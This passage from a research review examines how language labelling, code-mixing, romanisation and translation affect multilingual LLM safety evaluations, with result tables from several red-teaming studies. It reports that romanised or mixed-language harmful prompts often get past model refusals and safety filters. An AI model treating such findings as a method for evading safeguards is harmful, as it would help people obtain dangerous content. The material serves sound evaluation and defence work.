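The problem seen in Arabic also occurs in Norwegian, which has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. For *OpenLID-v3*, a native speaker rechecked a test set labelled Nynorsk and found that 40% of the samples were also valid Bokmål.

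In a safety comparison, a sentence that is valid in two dialects gives the model the same input whichever dialect it is labelled as. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 30% of sentences valid only in Moroccan Arabic, 10% of those valid only in Egyptian Arabic and 10% of those valid in both. If half of each dialect's prompts are shared and researchers count them in both groups, the unsafe response rates are 20% for Moroccan and 10% for Egyptian. If they exclude the shared prompts, the rates are 30% and 10%. The 10-point gap applies to everything people write in the two dialects, while the 20-point gap applies only to text that is distinctive to one of them.

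### Singlish as a separate category

Singlish is an everyday variety of English spoken in Singapore, with its own vocabulary and particles such as "lah". A Singlish sentence can differ from standard English by a single word, as in "I cannot stand foreign workers lah". OpenLID has no Singlish label and would probably label this sentence English.

Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, avoided this problem by fixing the language of each prompt in advance. Their test, SGToxicGuard, has 2,563 hateful statements in English, 2,314 in Singlish, 2,144 in Chinese, 1,581 in Malay and 1,871 in Tamil. They took these from two earlier sets of hate speech examples and gave six models from 2024 three tasks:

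- reply to a hateful statement in a conversation
- fill a blank in a hateful statement by choosing a social group or "I am not sure"
- turn a hateful statement into an engaging tweet

GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether the replies and tweets were hateful.

Most models rarely gave hateful replies in conversation unless the prompt included examples of such replies. In the fill-in task, all six models chose a social group more often in Singlish than in English. Mistral did so for 99% of Singlish statements and 18% of English ones.

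The table shows the percentage of hateful tweets when the prompt contained no examples. The merged column shows what the rate would be if all the Singlish prompts were labelled as English.

| Model | English | Singlish | English and Singlish merged | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| SeaLLM | 9.4 | 59.6 | 33.2 | 42.8 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
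| Mistral | 11.9 | 57.1 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen | 0.1 | 36.3 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 33.2 | 54.3 | 43.2 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5 | 32.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

Merging Singlish with English would reverse one of the results for Qwen, which wrote hateful tweets far less often in English than in Malay. The merged English rate would be almost twice the Malay rate. For GPT-4o mini, the 14-point gap between English and Malay would disappear. For SeaLLM, the gap would shrink from about 30 points to 6, and the merged results would no longer show that SeaLLM wrote hateful tweets most often in Singlish.

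The effect is this large because the test has almost as many Singlish prompts as English ones. If only 5% of the requests labelled English in a log were in Singlish, GPT-4o mini's English rate would rise from 1.5% to about 3%. The comparison with Malay would hardly change, but a reader could not tell from the English rate that the Singlish rate was 32%.

Some of the gap between English and Singlish may not be due to language. The Singlish statements are adapted to Singapore, so "immigrants" in an English example becomes "foreign workers" in the Singlish one, and models may treat these targets differently. The judge was also slightly less accurate on existing hate speech examples in Singlish (96.3%) than in English (98.7%). This difference is too small to explain most of the gaps in the tweet task if the judge was about as accurate on the models' tweets, but it matters for the conversation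 task, where many rates were below 1%.

The result also depends on the prompt. When Hu and colleagues added two examples of hateful tweets to the prompt, GPT-4o mini's rate in Singlish fell to 0.4%, below its English rate of 2.6%. The other five models still had higher rates in Singlish than in English.

Even with categories fixed in advance, some of the text mixes languages. One published Malay example, "I really can't tahan pendatang-pendatang macam kau", has three English words followed by four Malay words meaning "bear immigrants like you". Relabelling the test with a language identifier could move prompts like this from Malay to English.

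### Comparisons that a broad label can support

A broad label such as "Arabic" is enough for comparing two models on the same prompts, because both receive the same mix of dialects, so the mix cannot explain a difference in their average rates. Researchers can also compare Arabic with English if they state which kinds of Arabic they included and in what proportions, and the result then applies to that mix.

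Comparing the "Arabic" rates of two chatbots from their logs is riskier, because their users may write in different dialects. Two equally safe models could then have different rates, as in the earlier hypothetical comparison of models X and Y.

The unsafe-response rate for a broad language also gives very little information about the rates for smaller languages grouped under it. If 2% of the prompts labelled Hindi are in Awadhi and the overall rate is 5%, the rate for Awadhi could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because even at 100% Awadhi would contribute only 2 of the 5 percentage points.

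Researchers comparing closely related languages need prompts written or checked by speakers of each one. To test whether a model protects Egyptian and Moroccan users equally well, they also need to know where the users are from, which the text often doesn't show. Users' location is an imperfect substitute. Keleg and Magdy give the example of an Egyptian living in Kuwait, whose tweets a location-based method would label Kuwaiti.

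The choice of human judges can also make results differ between dialects. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) cites a study in which annotators were more lenient towards hate speech in their native dialect. If most judges of "Arabic" responses are Egyptian, a model could appear safer in Egyptian Arabic than in Moroccan Arabic even when it is equally safe in both.

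## Controlled safety experiments with mixed and romanised prompts

The importance of a mixed prompt's language label depends on how the model responds to the prompt. Controlled experiments test this response by giving a model the same requests in several forms.

Ideally, an experiment would present each request in English, in another language in its usual script, in that language romanised, and in a mixture of the two languages. None of the experiments below uses all four forms, and some of their results appear to disagree because they compare different forms.

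### Mixed prompts compared with English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, report some of the largest effects. They compared English questions with versions that mixed English with one of ten other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. The mixed versions followed the other language's grammar, and about 60% of the text was in that language. The study used 814 questions on widely recognised harms and about 300 on topics sensitive in particular cultures. GPT-4o judged whether each response was harmful. The table shows the unsafe-response rates, averaged over the ten languages.

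| Model | General questions, English | General questions, mixed | Cultural questions, English | Cultural questions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The text of the paper gives slightly different averages for phi-4B, 9% and 69%. The survey *A Two-Way Street* (2026) repeats these figures as the study's result without mentioning that they come from one of three models. The rise for Llama 3.1 on the same questions was only 21 points. On the cultural questions, Llama and Mistral already responded unsafely to about three quarters of the English versions, and mixing added about 10 points. All three models are small and now old.

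The experiment also cannot show that mixing caused the rise, because it did not include questions entirely in the other language. Unlike the English original, a mixed Hindi-English question combines two languages, but it is also mostly in Hindi, and in the published examples the Hindi is in Latin letters. GPT-4o was also judging different kinds of text, because the comparison pairs English answers with mixed ones.

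The number of responses behind each rate is also unclear. Every English rate on the general questions matches a whole number of responses out of 74 (5.41% is 4 out of 74), but most of the mixed rates do not. The two sets may come from different numbers of responses, or the mixed rates may be averages over several runs.

### Mixed prompts compared with the other language

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison that Banerjee and colleagues left out. It tested six models on 1,351 offensive or harmful prompts in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla and in a mixed form, in which a program had replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The models included newer ones, such as Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and TigerLLM, which specialises in Bangla.

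Two language models judged each response, and a third settled disagreements. A response was appropriate if the tested model refused a harmful request or steered the user towards a safe alternative, or if it gave a useful answer to a prompt that was merely offensive. Kabir and colleagues also counted how often the tested models complied with the harmful requests. Each table cell gives the rates for Bangla script, mixed text and romanised text, in that order.

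| Model | Appropriate responses (%) | Compliance with harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1 / 77.8 / 76.9 | 37.2 / 41.1 / 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 37.3 / 37.2 / 41.1 |
| Command A+ | 78.5 / 74.9 / 59.1 | 32.0 / 34.9 / 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 / 71.0 / 62.4 | 44.2 / 47.5 / 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 / 87.9 / 80.1 | 24.3 / 23.3 / 29.6 |
| TigerLLM | 72.2 / 73.4 / 59.9 | 39.8 / 35.4 / 21.9 |
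| Mean | 78.3 / 77.0 / 68.0 | 35.8 / 36.6 / 34.0 |

Mixing lowered the average rate of appropriate responses by only 1.3 points, whereas romanisation lowered it by 10.3 points.

This small effect of mixing is compatible with the large rises that Banerjee and colleagues found. A model could be about as safe in Bangla-based mixed text as in Bangla, but much less safe in both than in English. In that case, labelling the mixed prompts as Bangla would barely change the results for Bangla, but labelling them as English would make the model look less safe in English. Kabir and colleagues did not test English prompts, so their results support only the similarity between Bangla and mixed text. The two studies also used different models, languages and judges.

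Although the average difference is small, there were larger changes on individual prompts. Kabir and colleagues also asked the models to classify how dangerous each prompt was. When only the written form changed, the models changed their classification of 9% to 31% of prompts. In one published example, all six models classified a request in Bangla script as unsafe, but five classified the mixed version as safe.

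The response rates may be unreliable because the judges disagreed fairly often on whether a response was appropriate (kappa 0.56), and nobody checked the mixed and romanised prompts by hand. Replacing words one at a time also ignores the grammatical rules that bilingual people follow when they mix languages, so prompts in real mixed Bangla might get different results.

### Romanised prompts and the choice of outcome

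Romanising the prompts hardly changed the average rate of compliance with harmful requests, because increases in four of the six models were offset by decreases in the other two. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44% to 53%, while Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often.

Romanisation also reduced the rate of useful answers to merely offensive prompts, from 71% to 25% for Command A+ and from 76% to 33% for TigerLLM. Kabir and colleagues suggest that these two models did not understand the romanised text. A researcher who measured only harmful compliance would wrongly conclude that romanisation made them safer.

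The same problem affects the largest of these experiments. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages with 45,216 prompts. The average jailbreak success rate was 75.5% in the native script, 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% in mixed text. The rate was lower in romanised text than in the native script for every language, with the smallest drop in Tamil (68% to 45%) and the largest in Urdu (80% to 37%).

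The lower success rate for romanised prompts does not show that romanisation makes models safer, because the rate measures how often models agreed to do harmless tasks, not how often they gave dangerous answers. The prompts in the script comparison were tasks based on Wikipedia text, with added pressure of the kind people use in jailbreaks. Each model had to reply in a fixed format and state whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and an agreement to comply counted as a successful jailbreak.

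The required format also had a large effect. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri let the models reply freely, almost every wrapped task counted as a success, but they compared scripts only with the fixed format. The paper also reports that Sarvam 1 Base, a model specialised in Indian languages, abstained on 85% of the wrapped tasks and had a success rate of 96%, so the rates cannot all be shares of the same prompts.

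*IndicJR* also uses "mixed" in an unusual way, for prompts that alternate between lines in the native script and romanised lines of the same language. These prompts are not code-mixed in the sense used here, so a correct label would name only one language, such as "Hindi" or "Tamil".

Models again differed widely around the average. Romanisation lowered the success rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 9B and 9 points for GPT-4o, but hardly at all for Sarvam 1 Base and Qwen 1.5 7B. Most of the 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, such as Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, are from 2025.

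People also checked 600 of the responses, 50 in each language. The paper reports a kappa of 0.68, but describes it in one place as agreement between the two annotators and in another as agreement between people and the automatic scorer. After a third person settled disagreements, 26 responses (4.3%) counted as unsafe although both annotators had first marked them safe. All the checked responses were to the wrapped harmless tasks, so the check provides little evidence of how well the scorer would recognise dangerous answers to harmful requests.

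### Separating script, spelling, comprehension and language

A romanised Hindi prompt differs from an English prompt in language, and from a Devanagari Hindi prompt in script and usually in how regularly it is spelled. It may also be harder for the model to understand. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, separated some of these factors by testing ten open models on the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms, for a total of 12,000 responses.

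Language alone had a small effect on refusals. On average, the models refused 98.0% of requests in English, 93.2% in Arabic and 92.5% in Hindi when each was written in its usual script. Refusals fell much further when the written form changed, to 25.4% for Arabic in Latin letters and 31.8% for Hindi in Latin letters. They fell to 47.8% for English with altered spelling, so unusual spelling can greatly reduce refusals without a change of language.

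Irregular spelling is probably not the main reason refusals drop for romanised text. Arabic has no single standard spelling in Latin letters, but Bin Safi romanised the Hindi with a fixed scheme that gives each Devanagari spelling one Latin equivalent. Refusals still fell by 61 points for Hindi, compared with 68 for Arabic. People typing Hindi in a chat do not follow such a scheme, so the experiment does not show how models would handle their spelling.

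When models stopped refusing, they mostly did not give harmful answers instead. For Arabic in Latin letters, 64.2% of responses were off-topic, compared with 1.2% in Arabic script. Specific, usable harmful content appeared in only 1.0% of all responses, and in at most 4.5% for any model in any of the altered forms. Reporting only the refusal rate and treating every other response as unsafe would have greatly overstated the danger.

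However, the models could often work out what the altered requests meant. Bin Safi gave them a multiple-choice test in which they matched each request to one of four similar meanings. Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, compared with 25% for guessing, but refused only 5% of them. Models refused just 18% of the requests they had matched correctly. Bin Safi left out six of the 18 combinations of model and written form because they failed a check that the model could handle the question format.

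Bin Safi tested a possible safeguard by having five models first convert each altered request back to its usual written form and then respond to their own conversion. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, and one small Gemma model's refusal rate for the romanised Hindi requests rose from 34% to 86%. The models therefore still tended to refuse requests in their usual written form, but did not do so reliably when the text was altered.

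*Script Gap* (2025) reports a similar pattern in health care. Models used messages in Indian languages to assess how urgently patients needed help, and performed 8.6% worse on average when the messages were romanised. They often described the symptoms correctly in their written reasoning but still chose the wrong level of urgency. At the maternal health organisation in the study, 56% of messages were romanised.

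Better comprehension of romanised text may not remove the safety gap, because a model that understands the text well can correctly refuse more requests and also give more dangerous answers. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model that Bin Safi tested, refused 74% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, far more than most of the smaller models. It also gave specific harmful content in 4.0% of its responses to these requests, the highest rate of any model for romanised Arabic. In the Bangla experiment, four of the six models complied more often with romanised requests.

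Jamil and Rafi (2026) compared English, mixed and fully transliterated prompts in a study of Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. Bin Safi cites their work among several studies in which models answered harmful requests after they were translated or rewritten. A labelling rule based on script would label all three kinds of prompt as English.

Kabir and colleagues found further evidence that script matters more than mixing. When they trained a small classifier to recognise dangerous prompts using only Bangla script, its F1 score was 87 on Bangla script, 76 on mixed text and 39 on romanised text. Of two existing safety filters, PolyGuard missed 33% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script, 35% of mixed ones and 60% of romanised ones, while IndicGuard missed 30%, 32% and 63% respectively.

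Even a correct "Bangla" label can therefore combine two groups that a model handles differently. An identifier that does not recognise romanised text can make this worse by introducing outcome-dependent label errors. Suppose half of the Bangla prompts in a log are romanised and the identifier labels them all English. At the average rates from the Bangla experiment, the measured rate of appropriate responses in Bangla would be 78%, but the true rate over both scripts would be 73%.

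### Which part of the prompt is in which language

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* tests whether it matters where in a prompt each language appears. The researchers divided each harmful request into an instruction, such as "write a script", and a subject, which states what the script should do. They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish independently, giving nine combinations, and kept the connecting words in English.

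The researchers started with 300 requests and kept the 190 that they could divide clearly and that passed automatic checks in all nine versions. Two language models judged the responses. The table shows the share of requests that each tested model refused according to the second judge, whose rates the paper lists in full. It leaves out the two combinations of Spanish with Chinese.

| Instruction / subject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
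|---|---|---|---|---|
| English / English | 96.3% | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Spanish / English | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| English / Spanish | 89.4% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| Spanish / Spanish | 88.4% | 90.0% | 99.5% | 77.9% |
| Chinese / English | 93.2% | 95.8% | 98.9% | 81.6% |
| English / Chinese | 88.2% | 96.3% | 98.9% | 79.5% |
| Chinese / Chinese | 87.3% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 75.8% |

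According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of prompts in each of the nine combinations, and only 5 of its 2,691 responses to the full set of prompts were unsafe. For a model that refuses nearly everything, the label of a mixed prompt makes almost no difference to the refusal rate.

Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4% of prompts, depending on the language combination. By the main judge's count, it refused 13.7 percentage points more often when only the instruction was in Spanish than when only the subject was (95% range 8.4 to 18.9). It responded unsafely 11.6% of the time in the first case and 22.6% in the second. For Chinese, the difference in refusals was 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

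For Gemini, the difference in refusals was 5.3 points in both Spanish and Chinese. For DeepSeek, it was 5.3 points in Spanish and −0.5 in Chinese. None of these four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mistral's Spanish result remained significant, but the researchers added Mistral and GPT-5.4-mini only after seeing the results for the first two models.

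Script cannot explain the Mistral result, because Spanish and English use the same alphabet. Poor comprehension probably does not explain the differences for Gemini, the only model whose comprehension the researchers checked. Gemini correctly identified both the instruction and the subject in 70% of the prompts. Among the requests it understood in both versions, the differences were still 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, although the Spanish difference was no longer statistically significant.

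The refusal labels are reliable. Two people checked 185 responses, and the two automatic judges agreed with the final human refusal labels on 182 and 183 of them. The judges agreed with the human labels slightly less often on whether a response was unsafe, at 178 and 177. The results may not hold for every kind of harmful request, since the final set had no copyright requests and only three about chemical or biological harm.

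### Why word counts are not enough

The dominant-word rule labels a prompt by the language with the most words, regardless of whether those words give the instruction or name the subject. For example, if only the subject of the harmless request "Write detailed step-by-step instructions for repairing a bicycle" is put into Spanish, it becomes "Write detailed step-by-step instructions for reparar una bicicleta", which the rule labels English because five of its eight words are English. If only the instruction is put into Spanish, the request becomes "Escribe instrucciones detalladas paso a paso for repairing a bicycle", which the rule labels Spanish because six of its ten words are Spanish.

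The labels would be reversed in a request with a short instruction and a long subject, so the rule does not consistently separate prompts with a Spanish subject from those with a Spanish instruction. Yet Mistral refused these two kinds of prompt at very different rates. Labelling by grammar would not separate them either. The connecting words were English in all nine combinations, so the matrix language would probably be English in each.

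The experiment does not fully separate the effect of where the foreign words appear from the effect of how many there are. In Chinese, the translated subjects averaged 14.3 characters and the translated instructions 6.1, so translating the subject usually added more foreign text than translating the instruction. But the amount of foreign text does not explain the whole pattern. Translating the instruction into Spanish as well as the subject did not lower Mistral's refusal rate further (77.9%, compared with 76.3% when only the subject was in Spanish).

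Banerjee and colleagues tested Mistral 7B again on English questions with a few words translated, and found that the choice of words affected how often it gave unsafe responses. Translating a single word of one kind gave unsafe-response rates of 28% for Bengali and 51% for Spanish. Translating one to five words of another kind gave rates of about 64% to 65%, averaged over the ten languages, with little difference between translating one word and translating several.

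In the Bangla experiment, the share of replaced words made little difference to how accurately models classified prompts. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than in Bangla script, whether a prompt had relatively few or many replaced words. The shares did not vary much, however, so this does not show the effect of replacing only one or two words.

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* reports that performance on ordinary questions dropped by an average of about 11% across 16 language pairs when the questions mixed languages, but that models performed better on more densely mixed questions. The study did not measure safety, but its results suggest that a prompt split evenly between languages is not necessarily the hardest for a model to understand.

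The same labelling rule can therefore affect some models much more than others. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of requests entirely in English and requests with an English instruction and a Spanish subject, and researchers label them all English. At the rates in the table, Mistral Small 4's measured English refusal rate would fall from 88.9% to 82.6%, while GPT-5.4-mini's would stay at 99.5%. The gap between the two models would grow from 10.6 to 16.9 percentage points, even though neither model's handling of requests entirely in English had changed.

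## Translated test sets, where the language is fixed by design

Researchers can translate one set of prompts into every language they want to test. They then know each prompt's language without having to label it afterwards, and the requests are the same in every language.

A translated test set works only if each translation is in the requested language and still asks for the same thing. If the results are meant to describe a model's safety "in Cantonese", the responses should be in Cantonese too. A test by government institutes from several countries met all these conditions less often than you would expect from its design.

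### The ten-language joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants ran the tests in the months before February 2025 and first released the report that June. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which are both open-weight (anyone can download them). The models appear in the report as Model A and Model B, with no indication of which is which.

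The full test set had 699 prompts covering five kinds of harm:

- 400 from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime
- 48 from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese data set, on private and sensitive information
- 251 from CyberSecEval, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, and which the exercise calls jailbreaking

The teams used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. The languages were Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, plus English. Vij and colleagues count over 6,000 newly translated prompts, but the models received fewer than 5,300 because the Canadian team used only 148 in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

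People and a third language model then judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not enable harm. When the people and the model disagreed, the human judgement counted.

### Names, terms and meaning in the translated prompts

The translation rules produced mixed-language text. Translators had to leave personal names, computer code and file names unchanged, and keep technical terms such as "deep learning" in English unless they were sure of the official translation. The Canadian team describes its Farsi prompts as code-switched and could not tell how much the English words affected the responses.

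Converting names to the local script caused a different problem. One Telugu prompt asked whether Atsushi Kuwata, a student at Bunkyo High School, was Ainu, a member of an indigenous people of Japan. A model misread the name and school as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" but still gave the right kind of response, refusing to share private information.

Some of the jailbreak prompts deliberately mixed languages. In one prompt from the Japanese set, the instructions for a bank's chatbot are in Japanese, the customer records are in English and the final question is in Hindi. The model refused in Hindi. The Japanese team presents this as the model switching language, but the question was already in Hindi. The Japanese results therefore include a Hindi refusal to a Hindi question.

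Machine translation can also produce the wrong language. The Canadian team wanted Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, but the program often produced Mandarin and inserted simplified characters, so a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. A study that used the program's output without this correction would have labelled Mandarin prompts as Cantonese.

Other translations were in the right language but changed the request. In the Malay set, "Hello" became "Helo" in a prompt for an English-to-Spanish translation, and the model refused because "Helo" is not an English word. In a prompt about how to "forge" handwriting, the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds much less suspicious. Errors could also accumulate, because the Telugu versions of the Japanese prompts were made from English translations.

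Even when a prompt is translated accurately, the request may not be equally harmful everywhere. One prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had already expired.

### Acceptability by language

On average across languages, people judged 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. Model A stayed above 80% in every language and Model B above 60%. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with rates within about 10 to 15% of the English ones.

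The national teams report their results in different ways, so the table gives the clearest comparison available for each language.

| Language | Result |
|---|---|
| French | About 1 point from English on average; 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks, 6 to 8 points better on private information |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time for one model (26.3% in English) and 33% for the other (23% in English) |
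| Korean | Of 127 jailbreaks with different results in the two languages, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Mandarin | 65% and 67% of responses to jailbreaks acceptable for the two models |
| Swahili | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model; up to 31 points between the models |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English response was acceptable; in 6, neither was |
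| Cantonese | Unacceptable responses about as common as in English |
| Malay | Safeguards generally weaker than in English |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with some responses too garbled to be harmful |

Farsi and Cantonese look good here partly because their prompt sets did not include the jailbreaks, which produced the weakest results overall. The report says that it may have left languages with partial sets out of its main figures for this reason. Comparing them would have confounded language with prompt type.

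English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8% below the best language's for Model A and about 14% below for Model B.

More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses. The rest came from differences in the annotators' judgement. For example, a French annotator found practical detail in a response, while the English annotator found a similar one too vague. The main results are from a single run in each language, although earlier checks in English and Japanese gave fairly consistent results.

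### Disagreement between human and model judges

The model judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, it disagreed on 5% or less. These percentages seem to include disagreements about refusals as well as safety. The French team found that the judge agreed with people about acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals 8% of the time.

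Most often, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge usually missed refusals that did not come at the start of the response. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a direct refusal can seem impolite. Such a judge would therefore undercount refusals in Farsi even if the models refused equally often in both languages.

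The Japanese team published full counts for the 400 AILuminate prompts.

| | Unacceptable (people) | Unacceptable (judge) | Refusals (people) | Refusals (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 | 41 | 152 | 67 |
| Second model | 30 | 11 | 224 | 150 |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable responses and almost two thirds of the second's. It did not mark any acceptable responses as unacceptable. The models' rates of unacceptable responses differed by 12.8 percentage points according to the human annotators, but by only 7.5 points according to the judge. The annotators could see the judge's verdict and the name of the model, which may have made them agree with the judge more often.

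Human judgements varied too. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one changed their mind on a second reading. Only one person annotated the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu responses.

During the exercise, the teams added a "not applicable" label for responses that did not fit the original categories. Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for invented content, off-topic responses, gibberish and mixed-language text. How researchers count these responses can change a model's acceptability rate considerably. If a model gave 60 safe and relevant responses, 10 harmful ones and 30 that were gibberish, its rate would be 90% with gibberish counted as safe, 86% with it excluded and 60% with it counted as unacceptable. Many of the Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt, so the choice would matter most in the languages that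 the models handled worst.

### Responses in another language

Vij and colleagues report mixed-language responses in every language except English and French. The models also confused Malay and Cantonese with similar languages. Malay responses drifted towards Indonesian, and sometimes English or even Japanese. One published Korean response has the word for "understand" in Chinese characters.

The two models rarely answered Cantonese prompts entirely in Cantonese. One model replied entirely in English to 50% of them, entirely in Mandarin to 42%, and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 7%. For the other model, the shares were 3%, 43% and 42%. So at most about 1% of the first model's responses and 12% of the second's were fully in Cantonese.

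Because many responses to the Cantonese prompts were in English, the results show how the models handled Cantonese prompts but provide little evidence about their safety when writing Cantonese. English responses were also common for prompts in other languages. They made up 35% of one model's responses to Farsi prompts, more than 75% of one model's responses to Telugu prompts, and 62% of at least one model's responses in the Japanese team's AILuminate test.

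This drift varies with the model and the language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (October 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in English and 11 other languages, and reports that both models replied in the prompt's language at least 94.6% of the time in every language. The Malay team in the joint exercise suggested adding a sentence to each prompt to request a response in Malay. That would make the responses easier to compare, but real users rarely add such a sentence.

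### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the reasons for unsafe responses in a translated test with item response theory, a method for analysing exams. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the "students" are language models, the "questions" are harmful prompts and a safe response counts as a correct answer. In slightly simplified notation, the chance of a safe response is

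P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ converts any number into a probability. The four main components are:

- θ, how safe the model is in general
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder prompts are in this language overall
- τ, how much harder this particular prompt is in this language than the other components predict

The two remaining terms make smaller adjustments. δ allows a model to be unusually safe or unsafe in one language, and α measures how well a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

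In a constructed example with α = 1, θ = 2, β = 0, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the chance of a safe response in English is 88%. With the average τ values that Zhang and colleagues found, the chance falls to 80% for a well-translated prompt (τ = 0.125) and 71% for a badly translated one (τ = 0.582). Someone who compared only the rates would attribute both drops to the language.

To separate γ from τ, the method relies on 40 "anchor" prompts that seem to work much the same way in every language. If all the translations into one language were slightly stilted, the anchors would be too, and the method would probably count the effect in γ, as if the language itself were difficult.

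Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each available in ten languages. They collected ten responses to each prompt in each language from each of 61 configurations, about 1.9 million responses in total. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how random its output is, so one model can account for up to four configurations.

### Models that were less safe in English

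Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little training text. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations, and they represent at most seven different models. Grok's unsafe-response rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language.

Misunderstood prompts seem to explain little of the gap in unsafe-response rates between English and the low-resource languages. If Grok did not understand a Bengali prompt, it might give a useless response, which would count as safe. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check Grok's responses for signs of this and found them in only 2.2%. Correcting for these responses changed the unsafe-response rate by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained 6 to 9 points higher than the rates for the low-resource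 languages.

The pattern also appeared in XSafety, another multilingual test set, where 22 of 53 configurations were most unsafe in English. These included eight GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on MultiJail, while eight Grok configurations that had shown it there no longer did. The XSafety result makes the pattern less likely to be an artifact of MultiJail's translations, but the prompts affect which models show it.

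Poor comprehension does explain similar results for other models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the model Aya 101 had an unsafe-response rate 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English, but its comprehension score in Yoruba was only 0.28. GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate was higher in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%). *TukaBench* (2026) separated deflected responses from unsafe ones and found that switching from English to African languages mainly increased deflection.

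The language label was also a weak predictor of safety. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen safe result above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their full formula scored 0.94, but predicting from each language's average rate scored only 0.53. Average rates can still differ between languages, but in this test the model and the prompt predicted safety far better than the language did.

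### How much translation errors matter

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, but a few severe errors seem to have produced some of the largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with both extreme τ values and poor translations. For example, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and "roofie a drink", which means to drug it, had become "steal a drink".

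Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but if the judge still treats refusal as the correct response, it may count a helpful answer as unsafe. The request is then mislabelled even though its language label is correct.

Native speakers checked all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 (4.2%) as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% had some flaw. If all 40 of the worst translations changed a safe result into an unsafe one, they would add 4.2 percentage points to the unsafe-response rate, about as much as the entire rate of the safest GPT configuration. The weak overall correlation suggests that the real effect was much smaller, but a few bad translations could still explain small gaps between languages.

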